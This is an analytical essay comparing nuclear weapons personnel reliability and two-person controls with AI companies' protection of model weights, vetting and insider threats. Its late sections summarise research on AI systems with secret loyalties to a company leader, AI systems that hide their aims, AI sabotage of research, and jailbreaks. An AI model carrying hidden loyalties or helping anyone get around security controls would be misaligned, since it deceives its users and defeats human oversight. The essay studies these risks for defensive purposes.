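Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, compiled the Defense Department's annual PRP reports for 1975 to 1990. Over those 16 years commanders decertified about 66,000 people. In 1975 they removed 5,128 of the 119,625 people in the program, or 4.3 per cent. The rate peaked at 5 per cent in 1978. The program had shrunk to 66,510 people by 1990, when commanders removed 1,900, or 2.9 per cent.

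The table groups the removals by cause. The count for poor attitude covers only 1978 to 1989.

| Reason for removal | People removed, 1975–1990 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30.0% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20.3% |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16.1% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 10,132 | 15.3% |
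| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10.5% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 7.8% |

A falling removal rate could mean that people were behaving better or that commanders were watching less closely. Abrams found no evidence of laxer monitoring and attributed most of the decline to drug testing and the "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Surveys support his explanation, showing that the share of military personnel aged 18 to 25 who reported using drugs in the previous month fell from nearly 40 per cent in 1980 to about 14 per cent in 1985. Removals for alcohol abuse rose over the same years, and psychiatric and behavioral problems grew slightly as a share of all removals.

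The 1990 figure does not support his further conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, because it counts removals over a year. The number on duty at a given moment depends on how long such people go unnoticed. If they go unnoticed for six months on average, 1,900 removals a year imply about 950 people on duty at once (1,900 × 0.5), and if they go unnoticed for two years, the number is 3,800. Neither estimate includes people who are never caught. The figure also includes many people who were careless or unmotivated rather than unstable.

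We also cannot tell from the figures how many dangerous people the program stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 of the people in the program in 1990, or about seven people, would have deliberately misused a weapon. A screen that caught nine out of ten of them and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of everyone else would remove about six of them and about 2,000 others. That total is close to the number commanders removed. Any program that looks for very rare threats will mostly remove people who pose no such threat, although some of them may still have been too drunk or distracted to work safely.

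As Rowan (2015) notes in *A Perfect Record*, no one has ever launched a nuclear weapon without authorization, but the locks, the two-person teams and the rarity of people who would try may explain that as much as the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) does.

### Who found the problems

In the best-documented failures, someone other than the program's own reviewers found the problem.

In 1982, investigators for the House Appropriations Committee reported on drug use in nuclear units. As Abrams recounts, they identified four marijuana dealers in one Army missile battalion. A husband and wife who ran the business said 125 others in the unit were users. Twenty-three of the people involved were in the PRP and stayed in it because the Army lacked the hard evidence to deny them security clearances. At another missile site, a company commander ignored a subordinate's request for a drug detection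 program for three months, knowing he was unlikely to get replacements for anyone he removed. He acted only after some of his soldiers were arrested.

In 1989, about 1,000 of the 5,000 servicemen at Naval Submarine Base Bangor in Washington state were certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, and they handled some 1,700 nuclear weapons. That January, a young Marine killed himself while guarding the weapons facility. In the summer, police arrested a missile technician from one of the base's submarines for murdering an elderly couple, and a former senior officer at the base for killing two people. In January 1990, another missile technician killed two of his crewmates, a shop clerk and then himself.

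All four men had been PRP-certified, and according to Abrams, recent reviews had found nothing that might have led to decertification. There had been warning signs in at least two of the cases. The Marine had behaved strangely for weeks and had talked of suicide. The second technician was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered handgun and claim to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

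More recent cases involved groups. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests, sometimes by text message. By the end of the month it had implicated 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch force. Criminal investigators found the cheating while looking into illegal drug possession by officers at several bases. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

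The passing score was 90 per cent, but the Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, said that officers felt they needed 100 because commanders used the scores to decide promotions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents Happen—They Shouldn’t Lead to Nuclear Disaster* reports that some people blame the cheating and drug use among missile crews on high pressure and low morale. The cheating also undermined the PRP, because technical proficiency is one of the qualifying criteria and the commanders who certified these officers were relying partly on test scores that meant little.

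Security troops at F.E. Warren Air Force Base, a Minuteman missile base in Wyoming, formed a ring that used and distributed LSD. The Air Force began disciplining them in 2016, and the Associated Press reported the details in 2018. The Air Force punished fourteen airmen, and courts martial convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD. None was accused of using drugs on duty. Investigators uncovered the ring after one airman made a mistake on social media. Routine urine tests would probably have missed the LSD, because the Defense Department had dropped it from the standard screen in 2006 after years of very few positive results.

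The Air Force now screens its security troops under a program called Arming and Use of Force, which has the same essential elements as the PRP but different paperwork.

These cases are a biased sample, since the public rarely hears about people whom commanders quietly suspend in time. The 66,000 Cold War removals show that commanders acted often, though a court martial or a drug-testing laboratory must have found many of the problems first. Still, the cases show two ways peer reporting fails. At Bangor, people noticed something wrong with one man and kept it to themselves. At Malmstrom and F.E. Warren, many of the colleagues who should have reported the misconduct were taking part in it.

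### Whether the program deters people from seeking help

Suppose Lieutenant Park sleeps badly after her father's death and wants to see a therapist. She must tell the medical staff that she is in the PRP before they treat her. If the treatment might affect her reliability, she must also tell her unit, even if she sees a private therapist off base or by video. The commander may suspend her while he finds out more. If a clinician prescribes a sedating drug that could affect her decisions, the commander must hear about it immediately. While she is off duty, her colleagues will have to cover her shifts and may guess why.

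Critics say that people in this position often stay silent and keep working with a problem that treatment might have solved, so the commander knows less than under more forgiving rules. It is difficult to measure how often this happens, because someone who avoids treatment leaves no medical record. In his 1986 paper, Abrams observed that some commanders were also unwilling to give a psychiatric disorder as the reason for a transfer because of the stigma.

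The rule's defenders have a good argument for requiring people to report serious impairment, since a commander cannot judge a condition he has not heard about, and a launch officer on the wrong medication is a danger whatever her reasons for taking it. The argument is much weaker for grief counseling, because knowing about it helps the commander little and the fear of reporting it may keep people from getting help.

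The Defense Department has said since at least its 1993 directive that removal from the program is neither a punishment nor grounds for discipline. That statement alone seems not to have reassured everyone, and later changes have done more to reduce what a person risks by coming forward. The department's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Regulation* (2006) provided for "temporary decertification" as well as suspension. The current manual has dropped that category, so a commander can take someone off duty for a short illness without recording "decertified" in their file.

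After the Malmstrom scandal, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces, which criticized, among other things, how the services ran the PRP. The manual issued in January 2015 calls it "the commander's program" and forbids the services from adding their own requirements. The Air Force's 2024 text tells commanders not to remove people solely to avoid risk. Clinicians may describe a problem in general terms to protect a patient's privacy, as long as the commander learns what he needs to decide. For example, a clinician can recommend suspending a victim of sexual assault without revealing the assault. Commanders may treat past emotional trouble as resolved if it came from a bereavement or a broken marriage and has passed.

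These changes make it safer to seek help, but Park still has to report treatment that might affect her reliability, and the person who receives the report can still take away her job.

### What the criteria leave out

The PRP checks whether people are stable, sober, honest, competent and willing to do nuclear work. These qualities matter a great deal for stopping a rogue insider, because someone with large hidden debts is easier to bribe, and someone who drinks on duty is less likely to notice his partner doing something wrong.

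They reveal much less about what a person would do with an improper order from a superior. "Sound judgment", "personal integrity" or allegiance to the United States, as distinct from whoever is president, might lead an officer to refuse one. But the manual's interview instructions do not include asking how a candidate would respond to an order that seemed unlawful or mad. The Defense Department's 2016 policy defines reliability partly as "unquestioned loyalty", which does not encourage candidates to raise the subject. Chatham House, a London research institute, warns that unquestioning obedience to procedure can keep people in military hierarchies from using their own judgment in a crisis.

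The requirement for a positive attitude may also screen out doubters. The requirement makes sense because an officer who loathes the work might neglect it or refuse a valid order, and deterrence depends on officers carrying out valid orders. But an officer who asks hard questions about when he should launch can also seem to have a poor attitude. The Air Force removed Major Harold Hering from missile training in the 1970s after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

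If commanders tend to certify people who do not ask such questions, vetting would make each member of a launch crew less likely to go rogue. It would also make the two more alike in their willingness to obey, so both would be more likely to carry out a wrong order.

The commander's power to remove people adds to this problem. Loss of confidence is a mandatory ground for removal, and it does not require a crime, a diagnosis or a failed test. A commander could use it in good faith to remove an erratic officer, or in bad faith to remove one who had questioned his orders. The officer can ask for reconsideration, but the request goes through the same chain of command.

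## The case for copying nuclear practice at AI companies

The case for copying nuclear practice is strongest when the danger is a rogue insider. Selecting people for obedience may backfire if a leader gives a wrongful order, but it does little harm if the danger is an engineer who wants to sell the weights to a foreign intelligence service.

The argument starts from the value of the model weights, a single file that RAND calls an AI organisation's "crown jewels". Firewalls can keep strangers away from the file, but some employees need access to do their jobs. One of them could steal it, or an outsider could hijack an employee's account and get the same access. Requiring a second approval makes both harder, because the outsider would need two accounts and the corrupt employee would need an accomplice, who is harder to find if the company vets its staff.

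Requiring a second person is worthwhile even if it works imperfectly. In the earlier illustration, it cut the danger about twentyfold even though one would-be rogue in 20 could recruit a colleague. The controls can also be worth their cost if the weights are less dangerous than a warhead. Suppose a theft would cost a company $1 billion and the controls cost $5 million a year. They pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of theft by half a percentage point (0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million), even without counting the harm to the public.

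The US military has also used the two-person rule together with personnel reliability programs for decades. There have been no unauthorised launches in that time. Locks and luck may be part of the reason, but few other ways of controlling insiders have protected anything so dangerous for so long.

AI companies seem to have gone further with two-person controls than with vetting, perhaps because two-person controls are easier. Software can require a second approval, whereas vetting means asking employees about their debts, health and relatives abroad.

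### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic called two-party control "necessary to secure advanced AI systems" in its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*. It proposed that nobody should have standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for it, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying the most advanced models, and suggested that governments could require it of companies that sell to them.

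Anthropic's precedents for two-party authorization were bank vaults that need two people with two keys, and review by several people in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. It did not mention nuclear weapons. It added that major technology companies already used the same pattern against insiders and advanced attackers. When it announced in May 2025 that it had put two-party authorization in place for its weights, it credited "other security-conscious organizations" without naming an industry. Some advocates of two-party authorization cite nuclear security as the proven model, but Anthropic seems to have taken the idea from commercial practice, so its choice is not much of an endorsement of the nuclear version.

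The 2025 announcement accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic thought the model might significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so as a precaution it activated a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, including the one for access to weights.

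Suppose an engineer named Lena needs to examine a weights file that will not load. She first proves who she is with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone would not be enough to impersonate her. She then writes down why she needs access. A second person must authorise the request when she makes it, so she cannot collect approvals in advance. If that person agrees, Lena gets access that expires automatically after a limited period.

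Anthropic says this makes the takeover of any one account less likely to expose the weights. It also makes monitoring easier, because a thief's visit is hard to distinguish from those of dozens of engineers with permanent access. When nobody has permanent access, security staff have fewer visits to examine, and any visit without a matching approval is a reason for alarm.

The time limit is more useful when combined with another of Anthropic's controls, a cap on how fast data can leave the secure environment. The company called this control preliminary in 2025 and hoped eventually to set the cap low enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying a model before someone noticed. If, for illustration, the weights take up one terabyte, the cap is 10 megabits per second and each approval lasts four hours, Lena could send out at most 18 gigabytes per approval (10 million bits per second ×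 14,400 seconds = 144 billion bits), less than 2 per cent of the file. She would need 56 approvals to take all of it, and her colleagues could question her each time.

### Where the company version falls short of the nuclear one

Under the nuclear two-person rule, the second person must stay until the task is over and be able to recognise a wrong act. Anthropic requires the second party only to authorise the request. If Lena really has a broken file to fix but also copies it somewhere she should not, the colleague who approved her request may not know. The company then depends on its monitoring and its cap on outgoing data. A closer equivalent of the no-lone zone would be a shared session, in which a second engineer watches Lena's commands and can stop them. This would occupy the second engineer for the whole session rather than a few minutes, so it makes most sense for rare acts such as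 moving weights to a new site.

The two systems also differ in whom they are meant to stop. Anthropic intended ASL-3 to protect against "basic" insiders, meaning employees who neither have access to systems that process weights nor can request it. It classed employees who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, as "sophisticated" insiders and excluded them from the standard's scope, along with insiders working for a foreign state. Lena is a sophisticated insider by this definition because she can file a request. The control probably still hinders her, but the company did not claim to be secure against her. The nuclear rule exists mainly for people in her position, who have legitimate access and know how to misuse it.

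Anthropic said it would strengthen its protection against such people as it prepared for higher security levels. It also planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some evidently remained.

The company has also started using its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes to code that handles weights or security, while requiring extra human review of some other changes. A model does not get bored, which addresses part of Sagan's worry about inspectors who rely on one another. But two checks that depend on the same model will tend to miss the same things, so their errors will be very highly correlated, a problem that also weakens human pairs.

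Practice at other companies is uneven. Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study that set out five security levels for protecting weights, argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that the leading companies' public commitments showed no plan for robust security. His example was Google DeepMind, which planned only the second level for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level should stop opportunistic professional attackers, but not criminal syndicates or insiders. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study, found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft relied on different outside standards and used different thresholds for adding protection. It also noted that Google had tightened its security when a Gemini model came close to being useful for damaging cyberattacks. Companies may have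 changed their plans since these 2025 assessments.

### RAND's standards and the nuclear industry

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, is a detailed standard for the third of RAND's security levels. It contains 262 controls meant to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 lines of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND expects that a company can introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

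RAND's SL3, which is separate from Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3, is meant to withstand insiders as well as other threats. RAND adapted its controls from a catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains for computer systems of every kind. The catalogue includes "dual authorization", which requires two people to approve a sensitive command, and screening people before they receive access. Both nuclear practices therefore have counterparts in ordinary computer security, which a company can adopt without taking any view on nuclear weapons.

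An AI company would resemble a missile base more closely at the higher security levels, where the attacker is a powerful state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of rules for the fifth level, which should plausibly stop even a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers. Technical defences alone are not enough at this level, because a state can bribe, threaten or plant employees. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, on protecting research ideas, suggests that resisting such states could take isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

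Mitch and colleagues also drew on the nuclear industry, but they studied civilian power plants rather than weapons. The difference matters because the armed forces can order people to follow the two-person rule, whereas an AI company has to impose it on itself. A power plant is in a similar position to an AI company because a private firm runs it, and that firm has too little reason to spend on preventing a disaster when the public would bear much of the cost. The US government responded by requiring operators to obtain licences and adopt safeguards.

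Inspection is the most useful part of the comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants, makes operators report performance measures and any event that could compromise security, and focuses its inspections on plants with recurring or serious problems. Mitch and colleagues found that firms in other industries often fall short when they alone certify their own compliance. When auditors checked a sample of US defence contractors in 2019, they found that some lacked multifactor authentication, a basic protection that requires more than a password. An AI company could similarly announce two-party authorization and then let so many engineers bypass it that it protects very little. Power plant regulation suggests how to find out whether a company really uses a control modelled on weapons custody.

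Even so, Mitch and colleagues could not say which regulatory system produces the best security, because too little data on security performance is public. They also point out that nuclear regulators could draw on a history of failures, while no security lapse at an AI company is yet known to have caused great harm to society. A government deciding how strict to be therefore has to rely largely on its own estimate of future risk.

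### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, an allegation emerged involving a recording device at OpenAI. The company said it had no indication that anyone had improperly accessed its model weights, which neither confirms nor refutes the rest of the allegation. The case is still useful for working out which nuclear controls would matter if such an allegation were true.

If someone hid a recorder in a meeting room at an AI company, two-party authorization for weights would not help, because employees do not need approval to talk to each other. Encrypting the weights or capping the data that leaves the company's servers would not help either, because the recorder would never touch the weights or the servers. RAND distinguishes weights, which a company can gather in one place and guard, from research insights, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.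 Some of those insights could help a rival train a similar model without stealing anything from a server. A recording might also make a later theft easier by revealing who approves requests for access and which reasons they accept.

Other nuclear practices would be more relevant. If nobody could enter the room alone, planting a device would take an accomplice or an inattentive partner. A company could also put numbered seals, like those in Minuteman launch centres, on the furniture, sockets and screens in its most sensitive rooms and check them regularly. It could restrict each project to people with a need to know, as RAND also recommends, which would limit how much someone could learn from any one conversation.

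If the culprit were an employee, vetting might have uncovered a motive, such as debt or an undisclosed tie to a foreign government, and colleagues required to report odd behaviour might have noticed something. Staff vetting would not have helped against a visitor or a cleaner unless it covered contractors too. A two-person escort like the one the Air Force gives uncertified visitors would work in that case, but few companies would provide one in every office.

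A hidden recorder would therefore be a reason to copy nuclear practice for rooms, visitors and staff, as well as the second approval. It would not be evidence of whether two-party authorization works, because nobody would have had to get past that control.

### The cost to research

Nuclear crews rarely handle the codes or turn the keys, whereas AI researchers may need access to weights every day. Suppose 100 researchers each request access twice a day, and each request takes five minutes of the approver's time and ten of the researcher's. The company would lose 50 hours of work a day (100 × 2 × 15 minutes), or about six people's full-time labour. A company that spends billions on computing can afford this, but the interruptions may annoy researchers out of proportion to the time lost.

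Frequent requests may also make the control less effective. Suppose an approver handles 40 requests a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. She will see a malicious one about once a year (every 250 working days). By then she will probably be clicking "approve" out of habit, much as the crews at Minot assumed someone else had checked the missiles.

The best reply is to reduce the number of requests. Much research requires running a model but not copying its weights. A company can let researchers run experiments through tools that don't let them copy the file, and require human approval only for unusual cases. The approver then sees perhaps two requests a week and has time to read them. Anthropic concedes that security sometimes interferes with productivity but believes companies can limit the effect.

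Competition is harder to deal with. Nevo argues that a company that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage if its rivals do not. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees who described a lax approach to security, driven by a desire not to slow down. No company can solve this alone, but a rule that binds all the leading developers would put none of them at a disadvantage to domestic rivals. Developers in China might not face the same rule, so this answer is weaker for people whose main concern is losing to China. But much of an American lead might be lost if China could steal the weights.

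### Medical records and employment law

Copying the PRP in full would give a manager at an AI company access to employees' medical records. Members of the armed forces accept this, but a private employer usually has no right to demand it. US disability law generally lets an employer ask current employees medical questions only when they relate to the job and the business has a real need to know. Some nuclear posts also involve lie detector tests, which federal law stops most private employers from using.

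An AI company could probably leave out the PRP's medical checks without losing much. The Air Force has to worry that medication will impair a launch officer's judgement in the few minutes after an order arrives, but an engineer who approves access to weights can nearly always wait, ask a colleague or refuse until the next day. Dropping the checks would also avoid the PRP's problem of people hiding illnesses to keep their jobs. The parts most worth copying concern bribery, coercion and divided loyalty, so a company would look mainly at finances, foreign contacts and past conduct.

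The law also limits those checks. California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application. According to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the national security law forum Just Security, the state also requires employers who buy reports from outside investigators to tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy.

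An ordinary background check can easily meet those conditions, but they make it harder to look for spies, because a real spy could read the report and learn what gave him away. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can keep companies from checking for foreign influence at all. Just Security suggests that Congress override the procedural rules for a few sensitive AI jobs and leave the other protections in place.

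That proposal can hurt honest applicants. Mitch and colleagues warn that government databases contain incomplete and outdated records, which can flag the wrong person. An applicant who learns only that she failed, without seeing the report, can't point out that she has never visited the city where she supposedly met an intelligence officer. If Congress creates the exception, it should probably also provide an independent reviewer who is allowed to see the evidence, since even the PRP gives people written reasons and a review.

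### Foreign staff

The PRP accepts only US citizens. An AI company that copied this rule would lose many of its best researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure overstates how many people the rule would exclude, since some have become citizens and others are Americans who studied overseas. But losing even half that share would be severe, and some of those who left might go to work for China, which actively recruits foreign researchers.

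Such a rule briefly applied to Anthropic in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations. That decision covered only those two models, so other models and companies could face the same demand.

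The letter concerned the use of models, which is much broader than custody of their weights. A company can bar someone from copying weights and still let her do useful research, but it can hardly employ her to improve a model she isn't allowed to use. The episode is therefore a better argument against nationality rules for all staff than against strict vetting for a few keyholders.

Just Security recommends vetting people according to what they can access and judging them by their contacts and conduct, not by nationality alone. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or test whether the models can help with weapons would face questions about travel, business interests and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest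 scrutiny: a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks and standards adapted from those for government security clearances. These tiers resemble the PRP's distinction between critical and controlled posts.

Some nationality rules still apply under this approach. US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, although China is the largest source of elite AI researchers trained abroad. A company may need a separate licence for each person, and must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. The government's policy is to refuse licences that would give Chinese citizens access to military technical data. Just Security accepts that companies may have to exclude them from certain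 weapons-related tests, but argues that they can still do most other work.

### What companies cannot find out for themselves

A nuclear commander can draw on a government background investigation, but an AI company can only call references and search public records. It cannot check intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a foreign spy, so its vetting may miss the people a hostile state has worked hardest to place.

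National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued about a week before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. It listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help the agencies could offer. How useful this is to companies will depend largely on what the agencies provide. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, go further and argue that Washington must treat these companies' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

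Mitch and colleagues describe several ways the government could help. It could grant selected employees full security clearances, which would bring continuous checks of criminal, financial and terrorism records but would exclude non-citizens. It could carry out parts of a clearance investigation without granting a clearance, which could cover foreigners but would require new legal powers for the agency in charge. Most simply, a company could submit names and receive a pass or fail for each. Until its legal authority expired in 2023, a similar program required chemical plants to screen workers against the government's terrorism watch list. It identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access.

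Government help would also be slow and incomplete. The agency that handles clearances already has a large backlog. Mitch and colleagues point out that searches for spies and terrorists may miss an employee who is careless or needs money. The PRP's removal figures suggest this gap is serious, since commanders mostly acted on everyday problems such as drug abuse and negligence. Colleagues and supervisors are better placed than an intelligence agency to notice such problems, so an AI company would have to do that part of the vetting itself.

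## The case that nuclear controls cannot check the person at the top

Vetting and second approvals help a company catch employees who defy it, but they help much less when the company's leader gives a bad instruction and employees follow it. Skeptics of nuclear controls as a check on leaders note that the two-person rule is meant to prevent acts that nobody in authority ordered. Two officers who carry out an authenticated order together are following the rule. The rule therefore holds subordinates to the leader's orders, which strengthens the leader's control without limiting it.

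This argument concerns what the rules require, so evidence that some officers would disobey does not refute it. It would fail if US rules required the president to get someone else's agreement at any point between the decision and the launch, but they do not.

### From the president to the launch crew

Sole authority, the president's power to order nuclear use without anyone else's agreement, began as a restraint on the armed forces. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) recounts that after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the military planned to drop a third bomb on 19 August. When President Truman found out, he told military leaders not to use another without his explicit approval. His instruction addressed the risk that generals might act without the president, and included no safeguard against a president who might act badly.

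According to the Congressional Research Service, the president's power to order a nuclear strike comes from his constitutional role as commander in chief. If sensors detected an incoming attack, he would join an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior military officer) and other military leaders. They would describe the attack and explain his options. He could choose a prepared war plan from the "football", a case that a military aide always carries near him. If there were time, he could ask Strategic Command, which commands the nuclear forces, to draw up another.

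To order a strike, the president identifies himself to Pentagon officials with a code from the "biscuit", a card he reportedly carries at all times. The code confirms his identity but doesn't show whether he is sober, well informed or acting lawfully. He then sends the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which prepares to launch the weapons needed for the option he chose. Missile crews check that the order is genuine by comparing the code in their message with the one in their safe, but nobody in this process has to endorse the president's decision.

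In a September 2021 memorandum to Congress, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the "chain of command". He would join a "decision conference" to authenticate the president's order and make sure the president was "fully informed" of its implications. Both requirements could be met even if the president listened to all the advice and rejected it.

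The defence secretary has no veto over a nuclear launch. Under US law, the military chain of command normally runs from the president through the secretary to the commanders in the field, but the president can direct otherwise. In the Congressional Research Service's account of a launch, the secretary takes part only in the emergency conference, and no step requires his consent. He can try to change the president's mind, but the president can overrule or dismiss him.

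The main reason for this arrangement is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that time. Some analysts estimate that the mechanical steps would leave the president less than ten minutes to take in the warning and decide. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debating the decision.

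That reasoning is much weaker when the president wants to strike first. With no missiles on the way, he could spend days consulting others but still would not need their agreement. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and the Congressional Research Service finds no legal barrier to first use apart from the laws of armed conflict.

Those laws are the best objection to the claim that an order needs only authentication. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, has written that members of the military must follow orders "provided they are legal and have come from competent authority". An officer should therefore refuse an authenticated order to destroy a city for no military purpose. But the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a revised order more often than to refusal. Consultation gives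 senior commanders some influence. Launch crews have very little, because they have minutes to act and know almost nothing about why the president gave the order. Even a commander's influence depends on his willingness to object, because no lock blocks the launch until he is satisfied.

The nuclear communications network also supports the president's authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear communications cites some estimates that the network has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They help him learn of an attack, consult his advisers and reach the forces even while under attack. The Defense Department is now replacing old parts of the network, which can make a launch order more likely to get through but does not make the order more likely to be wise.

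### Pre-delegation

The claim that only the president can order nuclear use needs qualification, because some commanders had pre-delegated authority to order it during the Cold War. It is not publicly known whether any commander has such authority today.

Pre-delegation did not add a check on the president, because it let commanders act in his place but did not require him to get their agreement. In threshold-custody terms, this was a 1-of-*n* scheme. Suppose the president and seven commanders could each order a strike alone, and each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of doing so wrongly in a given year. The chance of at least one wrongful order would be about eight in 1,000 (1 − 0.999⁸), compared with one in 1,000 for the president alone. The real danger was probably smaller, since the commanders had instructions to act only in an emergency. But giving more people the power to order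 a strike alone can only add to the risk of a wrongful order, and reducing that risk requires someone who can block an order.

### Harold Hering's question

Major Harold Hering, a decorated veteran of the rescue service in Vietnam, lost his place in missile training after asking how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He asked in late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president, at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California.

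When Hering did not get an answer that satisfied him, he asked for a transfer to other duties. The Air Force instead moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership", and he appealed.

At the hearing, the Air Force argued that an officer who carries out a launch order does not need to know whether it is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was human and because an officer has a duty to do what is right for the nation. The board of inquiry sided with the Air Force in January 1975 and recommended his discharge.

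People still disagree about whether Hering was willing to launch. General Russell Dougherty said Hering always attached conditions and wanted to judge the order for himself. In a 2017 interview, Hering said he had always been committed to following orders, but would have done so with a troubled conscience unless he knew what checks applied to the president's decision. He had assumed there must be some checks.

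The Air Force reasonably argued that an officer underground cannot assess the president's mental health, and that valid orders might fail if every crew had to be sure of it before turning its keys. The crews therefore rely on someone closer to the president to check his judgement and stop a mad order, but the people closest to him can only advise him.

The case is useful evidence because the Air Force had to defend its position in a formal hearing, where it argued that legality was not the launch officer's concern. That is hard to reconcile with Kehler's account, in which members of the military have to follow an order only if it is legal, because an officer cannot refuse unlawful orders if he is not entitled to know which ones are unlawful. However, one case from 50 years ago cannot show how the Air Force would answer a trainee today.

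### Leaders as insiders at AI companies

"AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a similar argument about AI. It points out that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and that those people could refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI systems that are loyal to one person could replace them.

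They are particularly worried about "secret loyalties", where an AI system appears to serve its users or the public while covertly working for someone else. Foreign spies or government officials might create such a system, but the three authors think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. No other person would need to know, and that generation would build the same loyalty into its successors until some of them were running military equipment.

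This ranking of leaders as the greatest risk applies to secret loyalties, not theft of the weights. The two are closely related, though, because a leader with a private copy of the weights and no safeguards could more easily build a loyal successor. To guard against both dangers, Forethought calls for security that holds against senior executives.

The two-person rule could get weaker as AI improves, if Forethought is right. A second engineer is useful because she has her own conscience and might object. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. If that system also approved access to weights, it would approve any request from the chief executive that was not plainly illegal, so he would in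 effect control both approvals.

An AI approver could also be harder to intimidate than a human one, because it has no job to lose. Forethought recommends training AI research systems to refuse to help anyone get around security. But this protection would last only if the chief executive could not order staff to retrain the system.

The evidence for all this is thin. Researchers have built small demonstrations of AI systems that hide their aims, but no one is known to have attempted a coup this way, and the scenarios require AI well beyond what existed when the study came out in April 2025. The study also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards while seizing power. It still argues that they would help, partly because one person cannot remove government oversight alone, and partly because a leader may never consider seizing power unless he sees a clear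 opportunity.

### How Anthropic has defined insiders

Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks shows how one company has treated its most privileged insiders. A footnote in the framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, excludes "sophisticated" insiders from ASL-3, as described earlier.

The term "sophisticated insider" refers to access, not skill. It includes an engineer or chief executive who can file a request, even a careless one, but not a brilliant hacker in the sales department, who is a basic insider. The footnote does not cover a chief executive who has no access of his own but can instruct someone who does.

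The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic gave two reasons for the broader exclusion. First, its main concern about weapons was that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a trick that gets any user past a model's safeguards, seemed more likely than theft to cause this, and few employees were capable of stealing the weights. Second, its concerns about automated AI research mostly involved sabotage by AI systems, which would not require anyone to steal weights.

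These are good reasons if the worry is that thousands of amateurs will get help with weapons, but they don't apply to a leader who wants the model for himself, because he needs only one copy and already has people who can make it.

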